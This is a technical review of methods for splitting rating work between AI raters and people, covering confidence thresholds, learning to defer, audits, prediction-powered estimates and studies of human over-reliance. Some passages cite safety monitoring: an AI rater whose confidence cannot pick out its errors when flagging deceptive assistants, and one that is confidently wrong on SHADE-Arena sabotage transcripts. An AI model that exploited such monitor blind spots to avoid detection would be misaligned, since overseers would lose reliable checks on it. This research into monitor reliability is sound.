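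Xu and colleagues found a case where an AI rater's confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On 306 transcripts in which the task was to spot a deceptive AI assistant, GPT-5-mini was right 76.8% of the time, but its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level. They tried 39 ways of computing or correcting the confidence, and the best reached only 0.523. Its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was just 0.053, so it looked well calibrated by the usual test. They could apply most of the methods to only 30 of the transcripts, but the simple averaged confidence covered all 306 and had an AUROC of 0.509.

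Recalibration can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the ratings by confidence, so the wrong ones don't move to the bottom. On 191 examples from a wider mix of tasks, the same model's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.81. Part of that score may come from separating easy tasks from hard ones, which would help less within a single task.

The opposite fault, where confidence ranks the examples correctly but the probabilities are wrong, is less serious. A rater that reports 99% when it is right 90% of the time, and 90% when it is right 60% of the time, is badly overconfident, but a threshold at 95% still separates its more accurate ratings from its less accurate ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv likewise require only that confidence rank the examples correctly. The probabilities need to be accurate when a procedure compares the AI's confidence directly with a person's, or when the developer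 wants to calculate the threshold from prices and has no labelled examples to tune it on.

When confidence is measured in different ways, better calibration doesn't always come with better discrimination. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested language models on choosing the better of two responses. It introduced Simulated Annotators, a method that prompts the model several times, each time with a few example choices by a different human annotator, and averages the resulting probabilities. With this method, the older and weaker GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of 0.058, compared with 0.217 for GPT-4 when its confidence was the probability it gave its label. But GPT-3.5 had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.632 against 0.642. Using the new method with GPT-4 improved both of its figures, to 0.095 and 0.723. Asking GPT-4 to state its confidence gave an AUROC of only 0.550, although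 stated confidence was the better choice for Xu and colleagues, so a developer has to measure discrimination on the task at hand.

High discrimination is still not enough. If human accuracy falls as fast as the AI's on examples that are hard for the AI, the low-confidence slice contains many AI errors that people can't correct, and the human advantage in the gain identity is zero.

### Tuned thresholds and guaranteed agreement

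The threshold that performs best on one set of examples does so partly by chance, so reporting its accuracy on the same examples overstates the gain. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing their threshold. A range of thresholds beat the AI alone in their data, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but the result for the best threshold is probably slightly too high.

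The remedy is to tune on some examples and test on others, which is essential when there are many candidate thresholds and few examples. Xu and colleagues used 40% of their examples to fit the calibration and choose thresholds, and reported results on the other 60%. They searched in steps of 0.01, separately for each group of tasks. One of their rules had two thresholds and sent an example to people only if the AI's confidence was low enough and the people's was high enough. For this rule they tried 10,201 pairs of values for each group, with only 634 tuning examples across all groups.

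Tuning the threshold on held-out examples removes the bias, but the chosen threshold can still miss its target by chance. Jung and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to agree with the human majority on at least 90% of the pairs of summaries that it rated. The lowest threshold that met this target on 500 tuning examples also met it on the test examples in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits. Setting the threshold at 90% confidence, as if the model were perfectly calibrated, met the target in 42.0%.

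Their own procedure adds a safety margin:

1. Collect human majority labels for a few hundred examples, and have the AI rate them with a confidence.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the AI disagrees with people on the examples above it.
3. Work out the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop at the last value before this upper limit exceeds the target.

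Suppose *n* examples lie above the threshold and the AI disagrees with people on *d* of them. A disagreement rate is plausible if it would produce *d* or fewer disagreements with a probability of at least δ, which Jung and colleagues set at 10%. The upper limit is the highest plausible rate. If the target is at most 10% disagreement, a threshold with 5 disagreements in 100 examples passes because the upper limit is 9.1%, while one with 6 fails because the limit is just over 10%. The chosen threshold meets the target with a probability of at least 1 − δ, or 90%.

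In the tests, the system met the target in 90.8% of the splits, and the AI still rated 55.7% of the pairs. The system started with Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, and passed low-confidence pairs to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. Each model had its own confidence threshold. The guarantee assumes that the tuning examples resemble the later ones. To check how well it holds when they differ, Jung and colleagues tuned the system on responses from one group of chatbots and tested it on responses from others. It still met the target more than 90% of the time.

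The escalation goes from one AI to another and leaves some pairs unlabeled. A developer could send those pairs to people, but the guarantee covers only what the AI rates. The unlabeled pairs are also harder for people. On conversations with chatbots, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority label for the pairs that the AI left unrated, compared with 90.2% for the pairs it rated. This shows that the confidence measure tracks disagreement among people, so the pairs sent to people would be those on which a single person's label is least reliable.

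### Learning to defer

A threshold takes the AI's confidence as given. *Learning to defer* trains the procedure from records of what people and the AI got right. Mozannar and Sontag state the goal as a loss, the average number of mistakes by whoever rates:

loss = average of [AI wrong] × (1 − *r*) + [person wrong] × *r*.

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and *r* is 1 if the procedure sends the example to the person. The training algorithm can't minimise this loss directly, because the loss jumps between whole numbers and so has no slope to follow. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

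Madras and colleagues set up the same problem in 2018 with a surrogate loss that averages the two raters' losses, weighted by the probability of deferring. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of it on photographs, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on its training images kept falling towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the expert always looked like the worse choice.

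Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more label. The model gives a probability *p* to each ordinary label and to deferring, with all of them adding up to one, and the loss on an example is

−log *p*(true label) − [person right] × log *p*(defer).

Training gives credit for predicting the true label on every example, and for deferring on examples the person labels correctly. When the loss is minimized, a label whose chance of being correct is *c* gets the probability *c*/(1 + *h*), and deferring gets *h*/(1 + *h*), where *h* is the person's chance of being correct. The model therefore defers whenever *h* is at least as large as the best label's *c*, which is the rule derived earlier. For example, if the best label has a 60% chance of being correct and the person has a 75% chance, the label gets 0.34 and deferring gets 0.43, so the model defers.

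Estimating *c* and *h* separately and comparing them would give the same rule if the estimates were perfect. Training them together helps when the model or the data is limited, because the classifier can focus on examples the person rates poorly. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with a simulated expert who knew five of ten kinds of image and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate estimates reached 62.3%. In another test, they drew the expert's answers from real annotators, who were about 95.2% accurate. Joint training reached 96.3%, and separate estimates reached 95.1%, no better than asking the person every time. The two methods were about equally accurate on tweets that might be hateful or offensive.

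The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. For one simulated expert, the gap was only 3 points. When the system chose between the two by confidence, the gap grew to 44.9 points. Delegation that improves average accuracy can concentrate the remaining errors on one group of people, so developers should check the results for each group.

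Later work has mostly studied what guarantees a surrogate can provide. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) distinguishes two. A *consistent* surrogate leads to the best possible rule if the model can represent every possible rule. A *realizable-consistent* surrogate finds a perfect rule if the limited set of models in use contains one. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate has only the first property, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) aims to provide both. A developer can't tell from either guarantee how many labelled examples are needed, which is usually the practical constraint.

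Most of this theory covers training the classifier and the deferral procedure together. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extends that approach to several experts. But an AI rater is usually a large model that a developer uses without further training. *Two-stage deferral* suits this case because it keeps the AI rater fixed and trains only the procedure that chooses who rates each example. Mao and colleagues developed this approach in another 2023 paper, and Jain and colleagues describe their own method as part of the same line of work. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives a general form in which each expert, human or machine, has its own penalty on each example. The penalty can include both mistakes and the price of a label, so one procedure could choose among a cheap AI rater, an expensive one, a crowd worker and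 a specialist.

Such a procedure learns about accuracy only from examples on which exactly one rater was right. Suppose an AI is 87.7% accurate and a person is 75.1% accurate, about the figures for Jain and colleagues' raters. If their errors are independent, the person would be right and the AI wrong on about 92 of 1,000 examples with reference labels. The procedure would have to learn to recognize such cases from those 92, and there would be fewer if the raters tended to make errors on the same examples. A single threshold needs much less data than a trained model, which is a good reason to start with one.

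*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) separately estimates the probability of each label and each expert's chance of being right, then chooses the highest, instead of treating deferral as an extra label. The paper proves that the excess loss in training equals the sum of the errors in these estimates, and that this loss limits how far the final choices can fall short of the best ones. The method is similar to Raghu and colleagues' earlier use of separate estimates, but adds this guarantee. It is also practical for AI raters because when a new group of people joins, a developer can estimate their accuracy without changing the estimates for everyone else.

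### Confident errors and random audits

Every procedure of this kind leaves some AI labels that no person sees. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences above the threshold, which left about 125 errors. The 280 sentences that went to people contained about 111, so more than half of the AI's errors were in sentences that no person rated. The problem is worse when the AI's confidence doesn't indicate whether it is right. On SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent may be sabotaging its task, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high.

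The usual answer is a random audit, where people also rate a random share of the examples that the AI would otherwise keep. Because these examples are chosen without regard to the AI's confidence, they represent all the kept ones. The binomial limit that Geifman and El-Yaniv use for thresholds can also be used to work out how large the audit must be. If trusted experts check 300 kept examples and find no errors, the true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If they find 6 errors, it could be as high as about 4%.

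The auditors' accuracy matters a great deal. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of the kept examples. Auditors who are never wrong have a 95% chance of finding at least one error among 60 examples. Auditors who are right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would disagree with a perfect AI on 25% of the examples and with this one on 27.5%. They would need about 1,200 audited examples for that 2.5-point difference to equal two standard errors. A developer with a few hours of expert time should probably use them for the audit and leave the low-confidence examples to ordinary raters.

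Audits measure confident errors but remove few of them. Checking 5% of Jain and colleagues' kept sentences would take 82 extra ratings and find about 6 of the 125 errors. The larger benefit is that the developer learns how well people rate high-confidence examples. If people rate only low-confidence examples, the developer lacks this information and can't use it to correct a threshold or a trained procedure when the AI or the examples change. Random selection also helps with monitoring, because nothing about an output then predicts whether a person will check it.

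## Theory of estimating averages when humans rate only a sample

Many evaluations are meant to estimate a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's responses that are unsafe, which a developer may want to know before deciding whether to release it. Estimating a rate doesn't require a correct label for every example. A random audit of a delegation procedure also estimates a rate, the AI rater's error rate on the examples assigned to it.

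The best design is different when the goal is an average, because opposite errors cancel. Suppose an AI rater misses unsafe responses that make up 5% of the total and wrongly flags safe ones that make up another 5%. It is wrong on 10% of the responses, but its estimate of the unsafe rate is exactly right. A rater that misses 4% and wrongly flags none makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but its estimate is four percentage points too low. Human raters therefore need to measure only how far the AI's estimate is off and in which direction, which they can do with a modest random sample instead of finding each mistake.

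### The prediction-powered estimate

The AI rates a large set of examples. Both the AI and people rate a random sample from the same source. Then

estimate = AI's average on the large set + average of (human label − AI label) on the sample.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues published this method in *Science* in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. The first term is precise because the set is large, but it may be biased. The second term estimates and removes that bias.

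In an invented example, an AI rater flags 12% of 10,000 responses as unsafe. On 500 other responses, the AI flags 11% and people flag 15%, because the AI missed unsafe responses making up 6% of the 500 and wrongly flagged another 2%. Adding the 4-point difference to the AI's 12% as a correction gives an estimate of 16%.

The uncertainty also has two parts. With *N* examples in the large set and *n* in the sample,

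(standard error)² = variance of the AI labels / *N* + variance of (human − AI) / *n*.

The difference between the labels is +1 on 6% of the sample, −1 on 2% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784. The standard error of the combined estimate is about 1.3 points. The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 15% with a standard error of 1.6 points, and people would have to rate about 760 responses, 260 more, to match the combined estimate. About 94% of the combined estimate's variance comes from the sample of 500, so having the AI rate another 10,000 responses would hardly reduce it.

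Using the AI's labels alone would be worse than using no AI at all, because the usual 95% confidence interval would be narrow (11.4% to 12.6%) and exclude the corrected estimate. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently checked the prediction-powered method and found that its intervals contain the true value as often as they should. It also found that treating predictions as real labels gives valid results only if the prediction model is exactly right, which is unrealistic.

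Researchers often justify the shortcut by reporting that the AI agrees well with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that high agreement does not protect against false findings when a study compares several systems. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is likely because, when a rater's scores have little random noise, even a small, steady bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

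### How much weight to give the AI's labels

The plain estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. When the large set is very large, this happens if the variance of the AI's labels is more than twice their covariance with the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) fixes the problem with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (AI's average on the large set − AI's average on the sample).

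Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI. In this form, the AI's labels correct for an unlucky sample. The AI flagged 12% of the large set but 11% of the sample, so the sample probably contained slightly too few unsafe responses, and the human figure of 15% should go up a little. The best λ is the covariance of the human and AI labels divided by the product of the AI labels' variance and (1 + *n*/*N*). In the example, λ is about 0.7 and the estimate is 15.7%. The standard error falls to 1.2 points. Matching that without the AI would take about 850 human labels.

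A λ calculated from very few human labels is unreliable, so Arawjo's software, evalstats, pulls it towards a steadier value. It reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

An older correction works from the AI's error rates, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two approaches. The older formula is

rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

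In the example, the AI catches 9 of every 15 unsafe responses (60%) and wrongly flags 2 of every 85 safe ones (2.4%), so the estimate is 16.7%. Its standard error is about 2.0 points, which is larger than the standard error from the human labels alone. The formula uses people's labels only to estimate the two error rates and does not use the 15% rate at which they flagged a random sample. The formula is more useful when the human-rated examples are not a random sample, such as a test collection that is half unsafe by design, provided the AI's error rates are the same there as in real use.

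### How many human labels a study needs

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) turns the method into a two-stage study design. The AI first rates all *N* examples, then people rate *n* of them. The estimator is *doubly robust*, which means it is valid if either the model that predicts human labels from AI labels or the probabilities of selecting examples for human rating are correct. The investigator sets those probabilities, so they are always correct and a poor AI rater can't bias the result.

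Let ρ be the correlation between the human labels and the predictions made from the AI's. If every example has the same chance of selection, Kim's formula simplifies to

1/*n*\* = ρ²/*N* + (1 − ρ²)/*n*,

where *n*\* is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the AI. The worked example has a ρ² of 0.43. The table applies the formula to a study that wants the precision of 500 human labels.

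| ρ² | Human labels if the AI rates 1,000 | If the AI rates 10,000 | Minimum for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 474 | 452 | 450 |
| 0.2 | 444 | 404 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 375 | 306 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 231 | 155 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 52 | 50 |

The last column is *n*\*(1 − ρ²), the minimum number of human ratings needed, however many examples the AI rates. In one of Kim's own examples, the target is the precision of 200 human labels and ρ² is 0.7. People then need to rate 65 examples if the AI rates 2,000. With 100 human ratings, 400 AI ratings are enough. All these savings come from the formula, and Kim did not test them on real labels.

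The formula needs a value of ρ² before the study starts, usually from a pilot. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the study will have too few human labels. For example, if the pilot estimates 0.7 but the true value is 0.4, the 155 labels in the table give the precision of about 256 labels instead of 500. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also covers this planning problem and comes with free software.

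Kim takes the number of AI ratings as a choice for the investigator. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, instead start from one budget that pays for both raters, and work out what share of examples should get a human label. If an AI rating costs *a* and a human one costs *b*, the best share under random selection is

√[(*a*/*b*) × *E* / (*V* − *E*)].

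Here *V* is the variance of the human labels and *E* is the average squared difference between the human and AI labels. For yes-or-no labels, *E* is the share of examples on which the two raters disagree. In the worked example, *V* is 0.1275 and *E* is 0.08. If an AI rating costs a thousandth as much as a human one, roughly the ratio Dev and colleagues found in grading, the best share of examples for humans to rate is 4.1%, or about one in 24.

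### When the AI saves almost nothing

As *E* approaches *V*, the share in this formula rises to 1, and the best plan is to have people rate everything and drop the AI. This can happen even when the AI is highly accurate. Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe. The AI catches eight in ten of them and wrongly flags safe responses that make up 1.8% of the total, so it is right on 98% of responses. But *E* is 0.02 and *V* is only 0.0099. Under the plain estimate, 500 human labels combined with the AI's ratings would give about the same precision as 250 human labels alone, because the AI's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. With the best λ, about 0.3, the AI helps, but ρ² is only 0.24, so it can save at most 24% of the human labels.

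This is a serious limit because safety evaluations often look for rare failures. Accuracy is a poor guide to how much an AI rater will save, since a rater that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate here but save nothing. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that an AI rater is worthwhile only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. Kim counts even a modest saving as useful. Because AI ratings are now cheap, Kim's view is reasonable for large studies that tune λ, but at a ρ² of 0.1 the saving is at most 10%, which may not justify the work of setting up and checking the rater.

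Even a good AI rater can make a human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much as it would be without the AI, so the AI more than doubles the label's value only if ρ² is above 0.5. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are limited when the AI rater isn't accurate enough, and cite a 2025 paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data".

### Why rating only the low-confidence slice gives a biased average

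Having people rate only the responses where the AI has low confidence can produce good labels and still give an inaccurate average. Suppose the AI flags 1,200 of 10,000 responses as unsafe, missing 600 unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 200 safe ones. The true rate is 16%. The AI has low confidence in 1,500 responses, which include 250 of the misses and 150 of the wrong flags. If people correct all of these errors, the count rises by 100 and the estimate becomes 13%. The count is still 300 too low because the remaining errors are in responses that nobody checked.

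Applying the correction to the whole set doesn't solve the problem, because the AI's bias in the slice isn't typical of its bias elsewhere. Its net error in the slice is 6.7 percentage points, and adding that to 12% gives 18.7%. In this case, 1,500 human labels give a worse estimate than a random 500 would on average.

People can still rate a larger share of the uncertain examples than of the others if every example has some chance of selection and each human correction is weighted by the inverse of that chance. Suppose people rate a random 10% of the slice and 4% of the other 8,500 responses, 490 in all. On average, they find 25 misses and 15 wrong flags in the slice, a net of 10 misses. Each counts ten times, for a correction of 100. Among the other responses, they find 14 misses and 2 wrong flags, a net of 12. Each counts 25 times, for a correction of 300. The total correction is 400 responses,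 and the estimate is again 16%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues write the estimate as the average, over all the examples that the AI rates, of

AI label + (human label − AI label) × *s*/π,

where π is the example's chance of selection and *s* is 1 if a person rated it and 0 if not. An example with a π of zero can never contribute a correction, which is exactly what goes wrong when people see only the slice. Very small values of π are risky too, because a single error found there gets an enormous weight.

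### How often to sample the uncertain examples

The best probability of selecting an example for human rating is proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error on that kind of example. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a cut-off above which people rate every example. For yes-or-no labels, if the AI is wrong on 27% of one group and 4.7% of another, as in the example, the first group should be sampled about 2.4 times as often. Choosing examples by confidence saves only about 14% of the human labels, since random selection would need about 570 to match the 490 above.

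Kim's calculations for groups of examples support the same conclusion. A study of empathy ratings prompted them. In that study, agreement between experts and AI raters ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation. For two groups of 500 with ρ² of 0.8 and 0.3, people would need to rate 33 examples from the first and 61 from the second to match the precision of 200 human labels. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 labels instead of 94. Among the cases Kim considers, using separate rates reduces the number of labels most, by 12.9%, when the groups have ρ² of 0.8 and 0.1, and by little more than 2% when they have ρ² of 0.6 and 0.3.

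Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, tested this kind of selection on text that people had already labelled. Their method, *confidence-driven inference*, works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every text, then states how likely its label is to be right.
2. People rate some of the texts, and a small model learns from these to predict GPT-4o's error from its stated confidence.
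3. That prediction sets each further text's chance of selection, and the small model is refitted after every 50 to 100 or so labels.
4. The weighted estimate, with a tuned λ, combines everything.

The table gives the results with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means that the 500 labels were worth 650. The last column gives the share of trials in which an interval built from GPT-4o's labels alone contained the true value. The target was 90%.

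| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random sample | AI-only intervals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news texts | 64% | 61% | 90% |

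Matching the precision of 1,000 human labels took between about 250 and 750 labels, at least 25% fewer on every task. The large gains from selection were in the rows that measure how wording relates to a rating. Only the last two rows are averages, and for those most of the benefit came from using the AI at all. The comparison also overstates the benefit of selection, because the random-sample method gave the AI's labels full weight. Tuning λ would have removed that method's losses without changing which texts people rated.

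GPT-4o agreed with people more on the global warming texts than on the other two kinds of text, but estimating the link from its labels alone still gave the wrong direction.

Angelopoulos and colleagues report larger savings, but mostly when both raters were AI models. They estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4 to an older Claude model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The majority of ten ratings from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash stood in for the expensive rater, and a small model, Gemma-3 4B, was the cheap one. To reach a typical error of 5 points, active selection needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed. The settings came from comparisons of other models, which a developer starting a new task wouldn't have. In a second test, the expensive rater labelled the first 200 examples to set up the procedure, and the improvement was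 smaller.

On another dataset, of answers to questions with supporting documents, people provided the expensive labels. Active and random selection both beat human labels alone, but active selection was only slightly better than random. A version that used the cheap rater's true errors often did much better, so the confidence measure was the weak point. When an AI is confidently wrong, as GPT-5-mini was on Xu and colleagues' transcripts, selection by confidence rarely sends the errors to people, and it gives each one a large weight when it does. Gligorić and colleagues warn that badly chosen selection probabilities can make the estimate less precise than one based on human labels from a simple random sample. Tuning λ doesn't prevent this, because λ controls only how much the AI's labels count. A developer without evidence that confidence tracks errors on the task should sample at random.

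### What the human labels must be like

Unlike the basic rules for combining labels, the prediction-powered estimate doesn't assume that raters err independently. It does treat the human labels as the truth, so it estimates the average rating people would have given if they had rated every example.

This matters a lot when people are less accurate than the AI, as the ordinary raters in Jain and colleagues' study were. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's sentences are inaccurate. An AI rater that is right 87.7% of the time on both accurate and inaccurate sentences would mark 27% of them inaccurate, and people who are right 75% of the time on both would mark 35%. The correction would then move the estimate from 27% to 35%, further from the true 20%, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise but still centered on 35%. The method therefore suits a small number of labels from trained experts.

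The sample must also come from the same source as the examples the estimate is about. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* addresses studies whose human raters or outputs differ from those in real use. Its method adds ratings from an AI prompted to answer as particular kinds of people would. Like Kim's estimator, it remains valid if at least one of two conditions holds.

The standard error given earlier assumes that every example is independent, but *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* points out that questions from the same user may be highly correlated. If the 500 responses in the worked example came from 50 users with ten each, and the differences between human and AI labels had a correlation of 0.2 within each user, they would give only as much precision as about 180 independent responses. The standard error would be more than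 2 points instead of 1.3. Taking one response from each of 500 users would avoid this loss of precision without requiring more human labels.

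## Experiments on the attention and effort of human raters

In experiments, people's accuracy changes with the examples they receive, what they know about the AI and how often the thing they are looking for appears. The formulas for combining labels and delegating examples treat accuracy as fixed. Most of these experiments used photographs or medical images, so the direction of the effects is more likely than their size to carry over to rating AI outputs.

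### Who should decide who rates

A person could decide which examples to label and which to hand to the AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared this with an AI that hands examples to people. They gave 449 online workers 100 photographs each to label, with ten possible labels for each photograph. The AI was a Google image classifier that labelled 77 of the 100 correctly.

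One group of workers had to label every photograph. A second group could pass any photograph to the AI without seeing its answer, and was paid the same for a correct label whether the worker or the AI gave it. A third group also labelled every photograph, and the researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had delegated photographs to them. In this calculation, the AI's label counted where its confidence was at least 71.7%, the first group's average accuracy, and the worker's label counted otherwise.

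| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegates to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect choice of rater for every photograph | 89.9% |

The workers who could delegate would have scored higher by delegating everything, and they did not reliably beat the workers who couldn't delegate. The AI delegated using a single threshold and gained 10.0 of the 12.9 points that a perfect choice of rater could have added. The exact threshold mattered little, since any value from 65% to 81% gave more than 84% accuracy. The later journal article, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, reports the same difference between AI and human delegation.

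To delegate well, people must know which photographs they are likely to get wrong. Fügener and colleagues call this ability *metaknowledge*. Workers showed it on the 59 easier photographs, which at least 70% of unaided workers got right. Within this group, they delegated more often as difficulty increased. On the 41 harder photographs, how often they delegated was unrelated to difficulty.

A second experiment, with 453 workers, tested whether people lacked a good strategy for delegating or disliked using the AI. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked, a second was advised to delegate every photograph they rated below 4, and a third had those photographs delegated automatically. The first group delegated 13% of photographs and the other two 34%, so people were willing to use the AI. But accuracy was 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with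 automatic delegation, about the same as the 77.0% the AI achieved alone. On the harder photographs, people's average certainty was almost unrelated to how many of them were right.

Workers' stated certainty still predicted their accuracy over the whole set. When workers in the first group kept a photograph, they were right 43% of the time at certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. A combining rule only needs stated certainty to be informative on average, so a developer can use it there without trusting people to choose their own examples.

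In a third experiment, with 289 workers, feedback didn't help people delegate better. Half the workers saw the right answer and the AI's answer after every photograph. They delegated 12.4% of the photographs, compared with 12.0% for workers without feedback, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Delegation by the AI helped even when the AI was weak. When the researchers blurred the photographs, the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people's was 48%, but accuracy reached about 63% when the AI delegated some photographs to people.

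*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of 240 people, found that people's opinion of an AI influenced delegation to it more than their confidence in themselves did. They revised their estimate of the AI's accuracy at about half the rate that the evidence justified, and carried part of it over to the next task. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task meant a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people also overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks. If an AI rater were good at checking facts but poor at spotting deception, people who had used it for the first task would probably trust it too much on the second.

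### How people do on the examples an AI passes to them

The workers in Fügener and colleagues' third group rated the full mix of photographs and did not know about any delegation. In real delegation, people receive only selected examples and may know why those were selected.

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) had 196 people each label 20 distorted photographs from a set built by Steyvers and colleagues. The AI used the method of Raghu and colleagues to delegate photographs that a person seemed more likely than the AI to label correctly. Two groups labelled delegated photographs, but only one knew about the delegation. A third group labelled a random selection.

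| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Confidence in own ability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated photographs, people told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Delegated photographs, people not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random photographs | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation makes people more accurate and more satisfied, partly by raising their confidence in their own ability. A simpler explanation is that people did better because they had easier photographs. The groups labelled different photographs, and the procedure delegated the ones people were likely to get right. People also reported their confidence only after finishing, when those with easier photographs had good reason to feel capable.

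Delegation improved the final labels in either case. The AI was right on only 60% of the delegated photographs, and using people's labels for them raised overall accuracy from 75.8% to 80.0%. The gain identity implies that the AI delegated about 17% of the photographs.

Using only a threshold on the AI's confidence selects a much harder set of examples. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), 198 people looked for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. An AI had deferred all 80 photographs because its score was in an uncertain range. The researchers picked equal numbers that the AI had got right and wrong, so its accuracy on them was 50%. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's label, and 20 with both the note and the label.

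With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. The note about deferral alone raised this to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the note as a warning that the photograph was hard and looked more carefully, though the study did not record how long they spent. Volunteers labelling the wider collection had been right about 96% of the time, so accuracy measured on ordinary examples would have greatly overestimated accuracy on these photographs.

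Hemmer and colleagues found that telling people about the delegation made no difference, perhaps because extra care adds little when people already receive photographs they are good at judging. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their own result would hold across datasets and levels of expertise. Still, a note is easy to add and neither experiment found that it did harm, so a developer could reasonably tell raters that the AI was unsure while withholding its label.

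### Why people should rate without seeing the AI's label

Showing the AI's label did harm in the Serengeti experiment. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its label were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 points lower than with no message. When the AI was right, seeing the label raised their accuracy by 5.1 points. At those rates, showing the label raises average accuracy only if the AI is right on more than 63% of the examples, and it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred in the main test set.

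The harm was larger than the help because people and the AI found the same photographs difficult. Without seeing the AI's label, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Because they already tended to agree with its right labels, its wrong labels could change a larger share of their answers. Seeing the label also raised agreement with the AI by 11.6 points where people had low confidence, compared with 4.5 points where they had high confidence. People are also unsure about many of the examples on which the AI has low confidence, so it is a bad idea to show them its label on those examples.

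Jain and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, say that over-reliance is often a rational trade of effort against accuracy. In their own data, a person checking a sentence alone takes more than two minutes and is right 75% of the time, while copying the AI's label takes seconds and is right 88% of the time. A rater paid for right answers would therefore do well to copy. But the developer would be paying for a second copy of the AI's label, which can't correct any of the AI's mistakes. On the low-confidence slice, where people were more accurate than the AI, copying would also make the final labels worse.

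One remedy is to make people answer before they see any advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested measures of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they can reduce over-reliance. Combining labels or delegating examples goes further, because the person never sees the advice and so can't change a sound answer to match it.

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a post on a University of New Hampshire computer science site, applies the argument to AI raters. Commonly, a person reviews the AI's score and corrects it where they disagree. The post cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's answer first usually agreed with it blindly, even when it was wrong. If a developer then uses the "corrected" scores to improve the AI rater, those scores will still contain the rater's own mistakes, approved by a person.

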